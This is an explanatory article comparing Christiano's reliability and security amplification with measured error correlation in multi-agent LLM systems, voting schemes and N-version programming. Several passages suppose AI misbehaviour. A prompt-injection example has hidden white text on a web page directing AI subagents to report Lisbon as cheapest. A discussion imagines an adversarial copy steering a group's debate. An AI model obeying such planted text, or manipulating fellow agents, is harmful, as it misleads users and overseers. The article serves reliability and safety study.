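# Reliability and security amplification compared with observed error propagation in multi-agent systems

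## Splitting a task among copies of a model, and how the whole can fail

A large language model is a program, so anyone who can run one copy can pay to run fifty. An *AI agent* is such a model working in a loop: it reads its instructions, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result, and repeats until it reports that the job is finished. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a system built from many copies of a fallible agent could behave better than any single copy. *Reliability amplification* is his term for combining copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a system that is less likely to fail. *Security amplification* means combining copies into a system for which it is harder to find inputs that cause bad behaviour.

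In 2016 there were no general-purpose agents to test the theory on. Ten years later, software companies sell teams of agents as an ordinary feature, and researchers have begun to record how these teams fail. In both the products and the theory, a task is split into parts that are given to copies of a model.

### An orchestrator and its subagents

Suppose a user asks which of five cities (Lisbon, Vienna, Prague, Oslo and Dublin) has the cheapest monthly transport pass relative to local wages. One agent could research the cities in turn. In a team, the agent that receives the question acts as the *orchestrator*, which divides the task and assembles the results. It writes five short messages, one per city, each asking for the price of a pass and the median wage. Each message starts a *subagent*, an agent that handles one part of the task. The five subagents search at the same time, read perhaps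 thirty web pages each, and send back a few lines. The orchestrator then calculates the ratio of pass price to wage for each city and reports the city with the lowest ratio.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of this kind, gives two reasons to expect them to help. The first is that parallel searches finish sooner. The second is that each subagent has its own *context window*, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, so the orchestrator reads five summaries instead of the 150 pages behind them. A single agent would have to keep all of that material in its own window, and models tend to make worse decisions as the window fills.

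Because of the same separation, a summary from a subagent that misread a page looks just like one from a subagent that read it correctly. The orchestrator's requests can introduce mistakes too. *SemaClaw* (2026), a description of one such system, points out that these requests are written in ordinary language, with no fixed format that software could check. If the orchestrator writes "monthly pass" and leaves out "for an adult", one subagent may return the student price, and the error will enter the ranking unnoticed.

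As recently as June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication. He changed his mind after reading Anthropic's account of its own research system. By 2026, according to Ding and colleagues, mainstream coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all supported subagents. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) list parallel search, research, mathematics and finding software vulnerabilities among the uses of teams of agents, and cite a project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler.

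Splitting a task among copies of a model often brings only a modest benefit. Lyu and colleagues gave agents randomly drawn tasks that required building a whole program or library. Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of one agent. The gain was larger on hard tasks, where much of it seems to have come from extra checking. On one task, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with 47% of the tests passed, while a team reached 77%. A single agent reached 75% when given a short added instruction to study the original program first. With a newer model, a single agent reached 88% without that instruction, and subagents added 2 percentage points.

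Anthropic now tells business customers that they often have too many subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) recommends subagents when one agent's context overflows, when work can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles to pick the right tool. These reasons concern capacity and speed, and a team could meet all of them and still be less dependable than one agent. Anthropic also says subagents are good at verification, which is the use closest to what Christiano had in mind.

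### Capability amplification and distillation

Christiano became interested in splitting tasks while working on how to train a model to do things that no human can do or judge unaided. *Capability amplification* means combining many weak, fast agents into a stronger, slower one by splitting up the task. In an example from *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019), a question-answering system cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can answer the simpler questions needed to work this out. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano allows the weak system a second and the process built around it a day, so the scheme uses more time and computation to get better answers.

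When subquestions are split into further subquestions, the copies form a tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches one for choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The top question splits into usefulness, cost and risks. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The questions at the bottom are small enough for a single copy to answer. At each level above, a human at first, and later perhaps another copy, combines the answers from the level below.

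A deep tree needs an enormous number of copies. *Distillation* avoids running them all for every question. Developers collect questions together with the tree's answers, and train one model to produce the answer directly from the question. Copies of that model can then answer the subquestions in a better tree. Each round needs only one layer of splitting, because these copies have already learned to imitate a smaller tree. Christiano and colleagues call the whole cycle Iterated Amplification, and they got it to work on five toy problems with known answers. The experiments show that the cycle can learn stably. Because a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a human, they leave open whether people can split up messy real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

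One of the toy problems also shows the design's weak point. The model is given a table that maps each of up to 64 items to another item, and has to work out which item a given one leads to after many steps. To look 2*k* steps ahead, the system splits this into two subquestions, first which item is reached after *k* steps, and then which item that one leads to after *k* more. Both subanswers have to be right. Accordingly, Christiano and colleagues found that the combined system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than the model alone was on questions one level shallower.

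Small error rates compound from level to level. If the bottom level has an error rate of 1%, each higher level needs two correct answers from the level below, and nothing is corrected along the way, the error rate rises to about 2% one level up, 4% two levels up, and 27% five levels up. This is a calculated example, and its result is worse than anything in the experiment. Distillation does not fix the problem by itself, because a model trained to imitate the tree learns from the tree's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

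### Two ways to wire the same copies

The general version is short. Let ε be the probability that one agent fails at its part, and let *N* agents handle one part each. Suppose that any bad part spoils the whole, and that the agents fail independently of one another. All *N* succeed with probability (1 − ε)^*N*, so the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^*N*.

If each agent's failure rate ε is 1%, a team of ten fails 9.6% of the time and a team of a hundred fails 63%. For a team of a hundred to fail only 1% of the time, each agent can fail only about once in ten thousand tries.

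How well the formula fits depends on how much damage one bad part does. In the transport question, a somewhat wrong wage for Dublin may leave the ranking unchanged, in which case the formula is too pessimistic. It fits better where a single bad act is enough to cause harm. If one subagent out of a hundred deletes a customer database, good behavior by the other ninety-nine does not restore it.

The orchestrator could instead start three subagents on Dublin, all with the same request, and accept a figure only if at least two of them return it. A wrong figure then gets through only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails 1% of the time, again independently, that happens about three times in ten thousand. Doing the same for all five cities takes fifteen subagents instead of five and reduces the chance of at least one wrong entry in the report from 4.9% to about 0.15%.

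Both designs use the same model but differ in their *aggregation*, the rule that turns several agents' outputs into one, whether by voting, checking, merging or summarising. This difference is easy to miss because descriptions of agent teams usually focus on who sends messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classifies teams in that way. Centralised teams send everything through an orchestrator, decentralised teams let every agent exchange messages with every other, and hybrid teams do some of both. In independent teams, the agents work alone and pass their outputs to an aggregator. In the paper's experiments, this aggregator joined the outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, so the extra copies added text but did not protect against errors as they do in the redundant design.

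Both calculations assume that the copies fail independently. If failures are correlated, the tree is more reliable than calculated and the vote is less reliable. For example, if the copies always failed on the same occasions, a tree of a hundred would fail 1% of the time rather than 63%. A vote among three would also fail 1% of the time, more than thirty times the calculated rate. Copies of one model share the same training, so their failures are probably correlated.

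### Where the one per cent falls

A failure rate of 1% is an average over inputs, so it doesn't show how often an agent fails on each one, which matters most to a vote. Let θ(x) be the *per-input failure probability*, or how often one agent fails when it gets the same input x repeatedly. This can be strictly between 0 and 1 because language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can end differently. The overall failure rate is the average of θ(x) over all the inputs the agent receives.

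Suppose agent A fails with probability θ(x) = 0.01 on every input x, while agent B has θ(x) = 1 on one input in a hundred and θ(x) = 0 on the rest. If each agent runs once on each of ten thousand different inputs, each will fail about a hundred times, so they will look equally reliable. If each then reruns the inputs it failed on, agent A will fail on about one of them and agent B on all of them.

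Agent A is prone to *random failures*, in which one copy fails by chance while most other copies succeed on the same input. In the transport example, the subagent for Vienna might mistake the price of a yearly pass for the monthly price, even though nine in ten copies would read the page correctly. Running a second and third copy is a good remedy for such failures.

Agent B suffers from *shared failures*, which most copies make on the same input, so a vote confirms them. Suppose the first search result for Prague is an official-looking page with fares that went out of date last year. Nearly every copy will take its figure from that page. Whether the orchestrator runs three copies or thirty, they will agree on the wrong price, and their agreement will give it more reason to trust that price. Real agents presumably fall between A and B, with θ(x) low on most inputs and high on a few.

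An attacker looks for those few inputs. *Prompt injection* is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. For example, somebody who wants to promote Lisbon could add a line to a web page about its fares, in white text on a white background, telling AI systems to report Lisbon as the cheapest city. A subagent that obeys will return a false figure. It may also repeat the instruction in its summary, where the orchestrator will read it too. The attacker can try different wordings until most copies obey, causing a shared failure on an input that the agent would otherwise have handled well. A low average failure rate gives little assurance against such attacks, because the average describes ordinary inputs.

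Interactions between copies can also cause failures that no copy shows when working alone. The research group NERDS (2026), at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which copies of one model met in random pairs, each picked a word from a shared pool, and both earned a reward if the words matched. Some populations settled on a word that their members disfavoured when tested individually, so testing one copy is a poor guide to how a large group will behave. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. Settling on a word is not an error, and these agents had no orchestrator, so the experiments don't measure how often a working team fails.

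Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises a similar worry, that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into bad outcomes for a group. It reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they must interact as long-lived peers. An orchestrator uses its subagents as tools, which makes coordination easier, but the agents can still pass on mistakes.

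Christiano's proposals combine the work of several agents. Copies of a model vote to guard against random failures, and a scheme called meta-execution guards against attacks by ensuring that no single agent sees the whole input. Multi-agent systems now in use also combine agents' work, mostly for other reasons. Kim and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, describe voting as correcting errors on problems that agents answer in one go, but find that errors cascade in tasks with many dependent steps. The question is whether, and under what conditions, combining agents' work pushes the rate of rare failures towards zero or makes them more common.

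## Christiano's proposal for driving down random failures

Engineers protect computers against errors with the two-out-of-three vote used for the Dublin figure in the transport example. Repeating the vote makes the error rate arbitrarily low, so theorists can treat even very large computations as practically free of errors. In an October 2016 blog post, Christiano asked whether a group of AI agents could protect a long chain of reasoning in the same way.

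He needed such a remedy because each round of capability amplification tends to make the system less reliable. Suppose each round splits a task into ten parts, the whole task fails if any part fails, and distillation produces a model exactly as reliable as the tree it imitates. An agent that initially fails once in a billion tries will fail once in a hundred million after one round, and 63% of the time after nine. Christiano wrote that if reliability amplification does not work well, "cascading failures could well be a fatal problem" for attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

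### What counts as a rare failure

Christiano states the problem in terms of *policies*, which are rules that map every input an agent might receive to an output. The starting agent is a probability distribution over policies, so each new copy follows a policy drawn at random. The agent is *ε-close to a benign policy* if its total variation distance from some benign distribution is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. He also offers a simpler picture in which each copy follows an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε.

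Reliability amplification starts from such an agent and aims to produce a system of similar capability that is δ-close to benign, where δ is far smaller than ε. Without the capability requirement, the problem would be trivial, since a system that refuses every request never does anything terrible. As in *Capability amplification*, the designer may run any number of copies of the agent, and people may help with the thinking, as long as the process responds within a time limit such as a day.

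This definition treats a copy that fails as an opponent that does whatever is worst for the group. In a later post, Christiano imagined himself as the agent, struck one day in a million by "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". A scheme that can contain such a copy can presumably also contain one that makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a price.

The definition is generous in another respect, because it requires the benign policy to be benign on every input. Chance determines whether a copy is good or bad before the input arrives, so the per-input failure probability θ(x) is at most ε for every x. Of the two agents described earlier that each failed 1% of the time, the one with θ(x) = 0.01 everywhere fits the definition, but the one that always fails on the same 1% of its inputs does not fit it for any ε below 1. One reader of the post objected that the mechanism must rely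 on independent results, since three identical agents would not help each other. Christiano agreed and pointed to this part of the definition.

### Three agents and a vote

To make a single decision, the designer draws three agents from the distribution. The agents talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They hold an approval vote, in which each agent may support as many of the three proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. The outcome depends on how many of the three agents are bad.

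| Bad agents | Probability | If ε = 1% | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − ε)³ | 97.03% | Good |
| 1 | 3ε(1 − ε)² | 2.94% | Depends on whether the good agents can reject the bad proposal |
| 2 | 3ε²(1 − ε) | 0.03% | Assume bad |
| 3 | ε³ | 0.0001% | Bad |

Christiano counts the cases with two or three bad agents as failures. Their probabilities add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is close to 3ε² when ε is small, so halving ε cuts the total to about a quarter. In mathematical shorthand, the total is O(ε²), meaning at most some constant times ε².

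Whether voting improves reliability depends on the case with one bad agent, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the agents chose among the three proposals at random, the bad one would win a third of the time, so this case would contribute about ε to the failure rate, the same as a single agent acting alone. To improve on that, the two good agents must recognise each other, or a good action, more often than chance. Approval voting helps because a good agent can support the other good proposal without abandoning its own. If both do so and neither supports the bad proposal, each good proposal gets at least two votes and the bad one gets at most one.

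If the good agents always manage this, the group fails only when two or more of its members are bad, and a failure rate of 1% drops to 0.03%. Three such groups, nine copies in all, can then vote with each group acting as a single agent. By the same formula, this lowers the failure rate to about 3 in 10 million. A single vote among all nine copies would lower it further, to about 1 in 80 million, because five bad copies are needed to win that vote, whereas four can defeat the nested version if two are in each of two groups. But the single vote would require all nine agents to hold one discussion, while no discussion in the nested version has more than three parties.

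With one copy working on each part, the tree of a hundred parts fails 63% of the time. With three copies voting on each part, it fails 2.9% of the time, and with nine, about 3 times in 100,000.

In his own example, Christiano hopes to turn a copy of himself that goes bad one day in a million into a group that goes bad one day in a billion. The ideal formula would give one day in about 300 billion. He probably just chose round numbers, but he did have a reason to expect a smaller improvement than the formula gives.

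### When good agents miss a bad proposal

Let *q* be the probability that the bad proposal wins when exactly one agent is bad. The group then fails with probability

3*q*ε(1 − ε)² + 3ε² − 2ε³.

Drawing lots corresponds to *q* = 1/3, and the ideal case to *q* = 0. For any fixed *q* above zero, the first term dominates once ε is small enough, and the failure rate is roughly 3*q*ε, so the vote divides the failure rate by a constant instead of squaring it. Christiano thought this outcome was more likely because good agents will be imperfect both at reaching agreement and at detecting a bad proposal. He could only hope that the constant would be very good.

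Even a fairly small *q* makes voting much less effective. If the bad proposal wins one time in ten, three copies bring a 1% failure rate down to only 0.32%, and the hundred-part tree fails 28% of the time. Matching the failure rate of 3 in 10 million that nine copies achieved in the ideal case takes nine nested rounds of voting, which require 19,683 copies. If *q* exceeds one third, the group is less reliable than one agent. The proposal's value therefore depends heavily on how well good agents judge one another's work, and most of the limits Christiano lists relate to this.

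Christiano begins by noting that ordinary redundant computing relies on a calculation having one correct answer, on which all sound runs will agree, whereas many tasks that call for judgement have a range of acceptable answers. He imagines an agent that picks at random among 100 possible answers, of which 99 are good and 1 is bad. If copies with different good answers cannot agree at all, there may be no way to distinguish the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can never fall below 1%. Adding copies does not help, because a thousand of them would produce each answer about ten times, including the bad one.

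The subagents that looked up the price of a transport pass in Dublin could compare figures. If the orchestrator had instead asked for a paragraph of advice on moving there, three good copies would have written three different paragraphs, and it could not have judged them by counting matches. Each copy has to be able to recognise an acceptable answer that it would not have given itself. Christiano's scheme needs the discussion before the vote because it gives the copies a chance to do this.

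Discussion creates a further risk because a bad agent takes part in it. Christiano assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities, and thinks that any scheme would probably need this assumption. If most agents are friendly humans but a rare one is a malicious superintelligence, two humans who debate it will probably reach the conclusion it wants. Even when they can block its proposal, it probably has the deciding vote between theirs. Good agents who are just as clever can compensate by favouring the better of their two proposals. This doesn't work against a much cleverer opponent, because it will favour whichever proposal contains a flaw too subtle for them to foresee. If ε is 1%, a group of three includes such an opponent about 3% of the time, so in the worst case the group is three times as dangerous as a single agent.

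This assumption is easier to satisfy with copies of one language model than with a team of different models, because the copies have the same underlying abilities. A bad copy still has a slight advantage, since it can devote all its effort to persuasion while the good copies also have to find an answer.

On longer tasks, a group of agents can also come to depend on a single member. Suppose that three agents are repairing a large program. One wants to replace the database, another to rewrite the code that queries it, and the third to store fewer records. Each proposes a first step that makes sense only as part of its own plan. Once the group picks one of these steps, it in effect depends on the agent that proposed it. If that agent later fails, the other two can't continue because they don't have its plan. Voting again at each step would not restore the group's protection against one agent's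 failure.

Christiano's remedy adds the requirement that, for any private plan one agent could form, the group can develop a consensus version that serves the same purpose and that any surviving agent can follow. It would also be enough for each pair of agents to share a plan, if the third could arbitrate between them after a failure. Such requirements may be easier for language-model agents to meet than they looked in 2016, since much of what such an agent knows about its plan is text that another copy can read, although that copy may still be unable to judge the plan.

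Redundant computing triples the total computation without changing the individual runs. In Christiano's proposal, the agents must also criticise one another's choices within the same time limit, so each has less time to think about its own. Christiano did not know whether the group could make up for that loss.

### Gaining capability and reliability together

Reliability amplification therefore costs some capability, while capability amplification costs some reliability. Christiano's plan was to alternate them and come out ahead on both.

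If voting squares the failure rate, alternating it with capability amplification almost has to work once the rate is low enough. Suppose that two rounds of amplification more than recover the capability lost in one vote, and that each round multiplies the failure rate by ten. The two rounds raise the rate from ε to 100ε, and an ideal vote then reduces it to 3 × (100ε)², or 30,000ε². The cycle therefore improves reliability when ε is below 1 in 30,000. An agent that starts with a failure rate of one in a million ends up more capable and about 33 times as reliable, while one that starts at one in ten thousand ends up failing three times as often. The number of rounds needed to recover the lost capability does not depend on ε, so some threshold always exists, but the first agent's failure rate has to be below it.

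With a constant-factor gain, a low starting rate no longer guarantees success. Say that a vote divides the failure rate by *R* and costs an amount Δ of capability, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and adds Δ′. For each round of capability amplification, let the designer hold *b* votes on average. Reliability improves if *b* log *R* is greater than log *R*′. Capability improves if *b*Δ is less than Δ′. A suitable *b* exists only if

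Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*,

which is Christiano's condition. In words, splitting up tasks must buy more capability per unit of reliability lost than voting gives up per unit of reliability gained. With ten-way splitting (*R*′ = 10) and a bad proposal that wins one time in ten (*R* of about 3.3), the designer needs roughly two votes for every split, so a vote must cost less than about half the capability that a split adds.

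Christiano considered it quite plausible, though far from certain, that some procedure meets this condition and is efficient enough to use in training. The condition is hard to check because it treats capability as a single quantity, while Christiano regards many pairs of capability levels as incomparable. For example, an hour of debate might make a group much less inventive without making it any worse at arithmetic.

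Adding votes can reduce failures only so far, because the human who takes part in the process sometimes fails, and so does the learning method that distils the group into a new model. If distillation leaves a one-in-a-million chance of bad behaviour, the new model will have that chance even if the group it learned from fails only once in a trillion.

Christiano added the approval vote to ALBA, a program that expresses his training scheme in code. The program ran with mocked-up AI capabilities, so it made the proposal precise but did not test whether agents could carry it out. He said the addition moved one issue on the program's to-do list from "will fail" to the column for things needing improvement.

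### Whether training already removes some of the errors

A designer might not need a separate voting step if training filtered out random failures by itself. Christiano thought that whether it does depends on how the new model learns. If the model imitates an *overseer*, the slower system that supervises its training, and the overseer does something terrible 1% of the time, a faithful imitator will do the same. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and learns to prefer those that the overseer scores highly. If the overseer mistakenly gives a terrible action a score of 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, the action's average score is only 0.01, and a model that maximises its average score will avoid it. Real training does not maximise perfectly, so a small chance of a bad decision remains, and it could still grow with each round of capability amplification.

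Richard Möhn set out to study this with funding from Christiano. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to take the code from Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's experiments, convert it to reinforcement learning, introduce failures in the overseer, and see how the overall failure rate changes. Möhn wanted to find out whether capability amplification always needs explicit reliability amplification.

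The project produced one useful result. In Möhn's first experiments, a tiny model learned easy tasks from the overseer's answers, as in the original method, and became more reliable than the overseer. Möhn found this encouraging, and said the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of mistakes. Möhn left alignment research in 2020. The project's main documents include an analysis of how to build the reinforcement-learning version but no report of experiments with it.

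The likely explanation is that scattered errors have no pattern for a model to learn. If 99 training examples fit the right rule and one contradicts it, the model does best by learning the rule, so training acts somewhat like a vote among the examples. This would amplify reliability with little extra work, but it would depend on the same favourable conditions as the ideal vote. Those conditions held here because the tasks had right answers that the sound examples shared, and the errors did not all fall in the same place. Möhn's result is too small to show how far this would carry over to a large model doing open-ended work.

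### Inputs that defeat most copies

A commenter on Christiano's post raised the main objection, which is that the scheme seems to require a small probability of failure on every input. If the agent is very likely to fail on some question, voting makes failure more likely. For instance, if each copy has a 90% chance of failing on an input, a majority vote of three copies will fail 97% of the time.

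The commenter then saw that Christiano had assigned such inputs to security amplification, which is meant to make inputs with a high θ(x) harder to find. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce the failures that remain on all other inputs, where θ(x) is low. Christiano also relies on this division when he discusses security amplification, arguing that a defence against attackers only has to stop attacks that succeed with substantial probability because he hopes voting can then handle those that succeed occasionally. He expected the two problems to need quite different solutions, and each solution to need a starting agent that is already fairly good.

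This answers the objection by definition, but it makes the voting scheme depend on a second scheme that also has to work. The commenter was also puzzled about the failures themselves. Reliability amplification seemed to be aimed at a change in the agent's motives, after which nothing it did could be trusted. The commenter expected a particular input to trigger such a change, and didn't see why it would happen at random, whatever the input. If the agents only saw inputs too small and simple to trigger it, the commenter didn't see why they would fail at all.

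One unlucky word choice early in a run can lead a language model agent to act in a way that most copies would not, even on an ordinary input. Voting among copies is a sensible response to these failures, but Christiano's squared failure rate does not apply to failures that most copies share.

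## What voting does to failures that copies share

On its first flight in June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers. The software on one produced a number too large for the system to handle, so that computer shut down and passed control to the other, which did the same a few milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses the case to show how wrong engineers can be when they assume that backups fail independently. Copies of a model can also fail together, and how much voting among them helps depends on how the failure probability θ(x) varies across inputs x.

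### One half as the dividing line

The basic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, adding voters makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters has the opposite effect.

Condorcet's voters have a fixed chance of error. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), lets that chance vary with the input. The report studies N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority of the outputs. It defines θ(x) as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. The same mathematics applies to repeated runs of one model.

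Suppose *N* copies vote on one input, with *N* odd. Most of them fail with probability

h(θ, *N*) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) θ^*k* (1 − θ)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *N*. The failure rate of the whole is the average of h over the inputs. As *N* grows, the share of copies that fail on x settles at θ(x). If θ(x) is below one half, the failing copies end up in the minority and h goes to 0. If θ(x) is above one half, h goes to 1. Leaving aside inputs that sit exactly at one half, a very large vote therefore fails at a rate equal to the share of inputs on which θ(x) exceeds one half. A small vote can do slightly better than this limit, but any vote fails more than half the time on those inputs, so no number of copies gets the rate below half of their share.

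Voting among three copies changes the failure probability θ on an input by θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1). Failure becomes less likely when θ is below one half and more likely when θ is above it, by at most about 10 percentage points in either case.

The formula requires the copies to be independent once the input is fixed. Separate runs of a model meet this condition because each is sampled separately, but copies that exchange messages before they vote, as in Christiano's scheme, do not.

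Eckhardt and Lee also count the vote as lost whenever most copies fail, even if their wrong answers differ. In practice, scattered errors are less dangerous, and a failure rate of one half is the dividing line only when the errors coincide. If copies fail 60% of the time but divide evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer still wins with 40% of the votes, because each wrong answer gets only 10%.

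### An agent that fails one time in a hundred

Suppose an agent has θ(x) = 0.8 on 0.5% of its inputs and 0.006 on the rest, so that a single copy fails 1.0% of the time. The last column of the table gives the rate an engineer would predict from that 1.0% by assuming that copies fail independently.

| Copies voting | Failure on the bad inputs | Failure on the rest | Overall failure | Prediction from independence |
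|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.011% | 0.46% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.0002% | 0.47% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 0.0000001% | 0.49% | 0.000001% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 0.50% | 0% |

Three copies are the best choice here because they remove nearly all the failures on ordinary inputs, and further copies only make failure on the bad inputs more certain. Assuming that copies fail independently gives a predicted failure rate that is too low by a factor of 15 with three copies, and the prediction gets worse with each added copy.

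Voting reduces this agent's total failures but makes failure more likely on the bad inputs. Over a million inputs, one copy fails about 10,000 times, with 4,000 of the failures on the 5,000 bad inputs. A vote of nine copies fails about 4,900 times, nearly all of them on the bad inputs. The vote therefore helps somebody who sends a varied stream of ordinary requests, but it hurts somebody whose request is one of the 5,000, because a single copy gets such a request right one time in five, and asking it three times produces at least one right answer about half the time. The vote also helps an attacker, who will pick one of the 5,000.

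A better agent can gain less from voting than a worse one. If θ(x) on the ordinary inputs were 0.0005 instead of 0.006, one copy would fail 0.45% of the time, and a vote among many copies would raise the failure rate to 0.50%. Training that removes scattered mistakes but leaves systematic ones would reduce what an agent gains from voting.

### Programs written separately from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee also proved that failures are not independent, even between programs written separately, if some inputs are harder than others. Two copies both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs they fail together at a rate equal to the average of θ². If their failures were independent, the rate would be the square of the average of θ. The actual rate is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if θ is the same on practically every input. Two copies of the agent in the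 table fail together on 0.32% of inputs, about 33 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program, which decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

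About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of such systems made several of the shared mistakes.

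This disproves independence, but a vote of all 27 programs would still have been right on all one million inputs, because at most eight programs were wrong on any one input. Knight and Leveson thought that using more versions might achieve the reliability that a vote of three could not.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even across languages, because they computed the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

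Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for all possible trios. More than half of the original failures came from one poor program, which any two better ones can outvote, so the improvement among the other 47 was smaller than these averages suggest. Voting did not remove the shared mistake about circles, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs. A vote of all 48 programs would have made no errors, because 27 of them never failed.

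### How far the errors of language models overlap

The right answer always had a majority on the missile problem, but on some other tasks it does not. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges.

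Kohli summarises the overlap as an *effective number of votes*,

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6.

Some of the shared "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. That disagreement explains only a small part of the result, since the effective number rose only to 2.7 on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators chose the same answer. It was 2.0 on a different test, in which the judges picked the better of two responses and each item had a fixed right answer.

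*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a method for labelling e-commerce data, reports a similar figure of about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. That panel still beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel lost to its best member on three of four tests and practically tied with it on the fourth.

Larger collections of models show the overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong options are presumably tempting to anyone.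 Whatever its cause, this agreement can give a wrong answer the majority in a vote.

Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, compared only those from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that two models would reach merely by being accurate. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will be worse at catching one another's.

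None of these figures is enough to predict the effect of voting. The agent in the table has an error correlation of 0.32, close to the measured values. A second agent that fails with probability 0.325 on 3.07% of inputs, and never on the rest, has the same average failure rate and correlation. With three votes, it fails 0.76% of the time, compared with 0.46% for the first agent, but adding more votes drives its failure rate toward zero because θ(x) never exceeds one half. Eckhardt and Lee had this kind of difficulty in mind when they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem.

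A tester has to run the same inputs repeatedly to tell the two agents apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores such reruns by estimating a success rate *p* for each task and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. The score is 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Because constant failure and constant success score the same, anyone planning a vote also needs the individual success rates. Voting would make results worse on tasks with *p* below one half. A set of 200 tasks would include none of the bad inputs from the worked example about a third of the time.

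### Changing the model, the prompt or the evidence

Mixing models helps when their weaknesses differ. If model A always fails on an input that B and C always handle, three copies of A will fail on it every time, while a vote among A, B and C will succeed. But on an input that only A can handle, B and C will outvote A.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures the net result of these effects. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, simulated votes among the rest, and compared the improvement from each vote with the improvement expected if failures were independent. The table shows how much of the expected improvement a vote of three achieved.

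| What the programs had in common or varied | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
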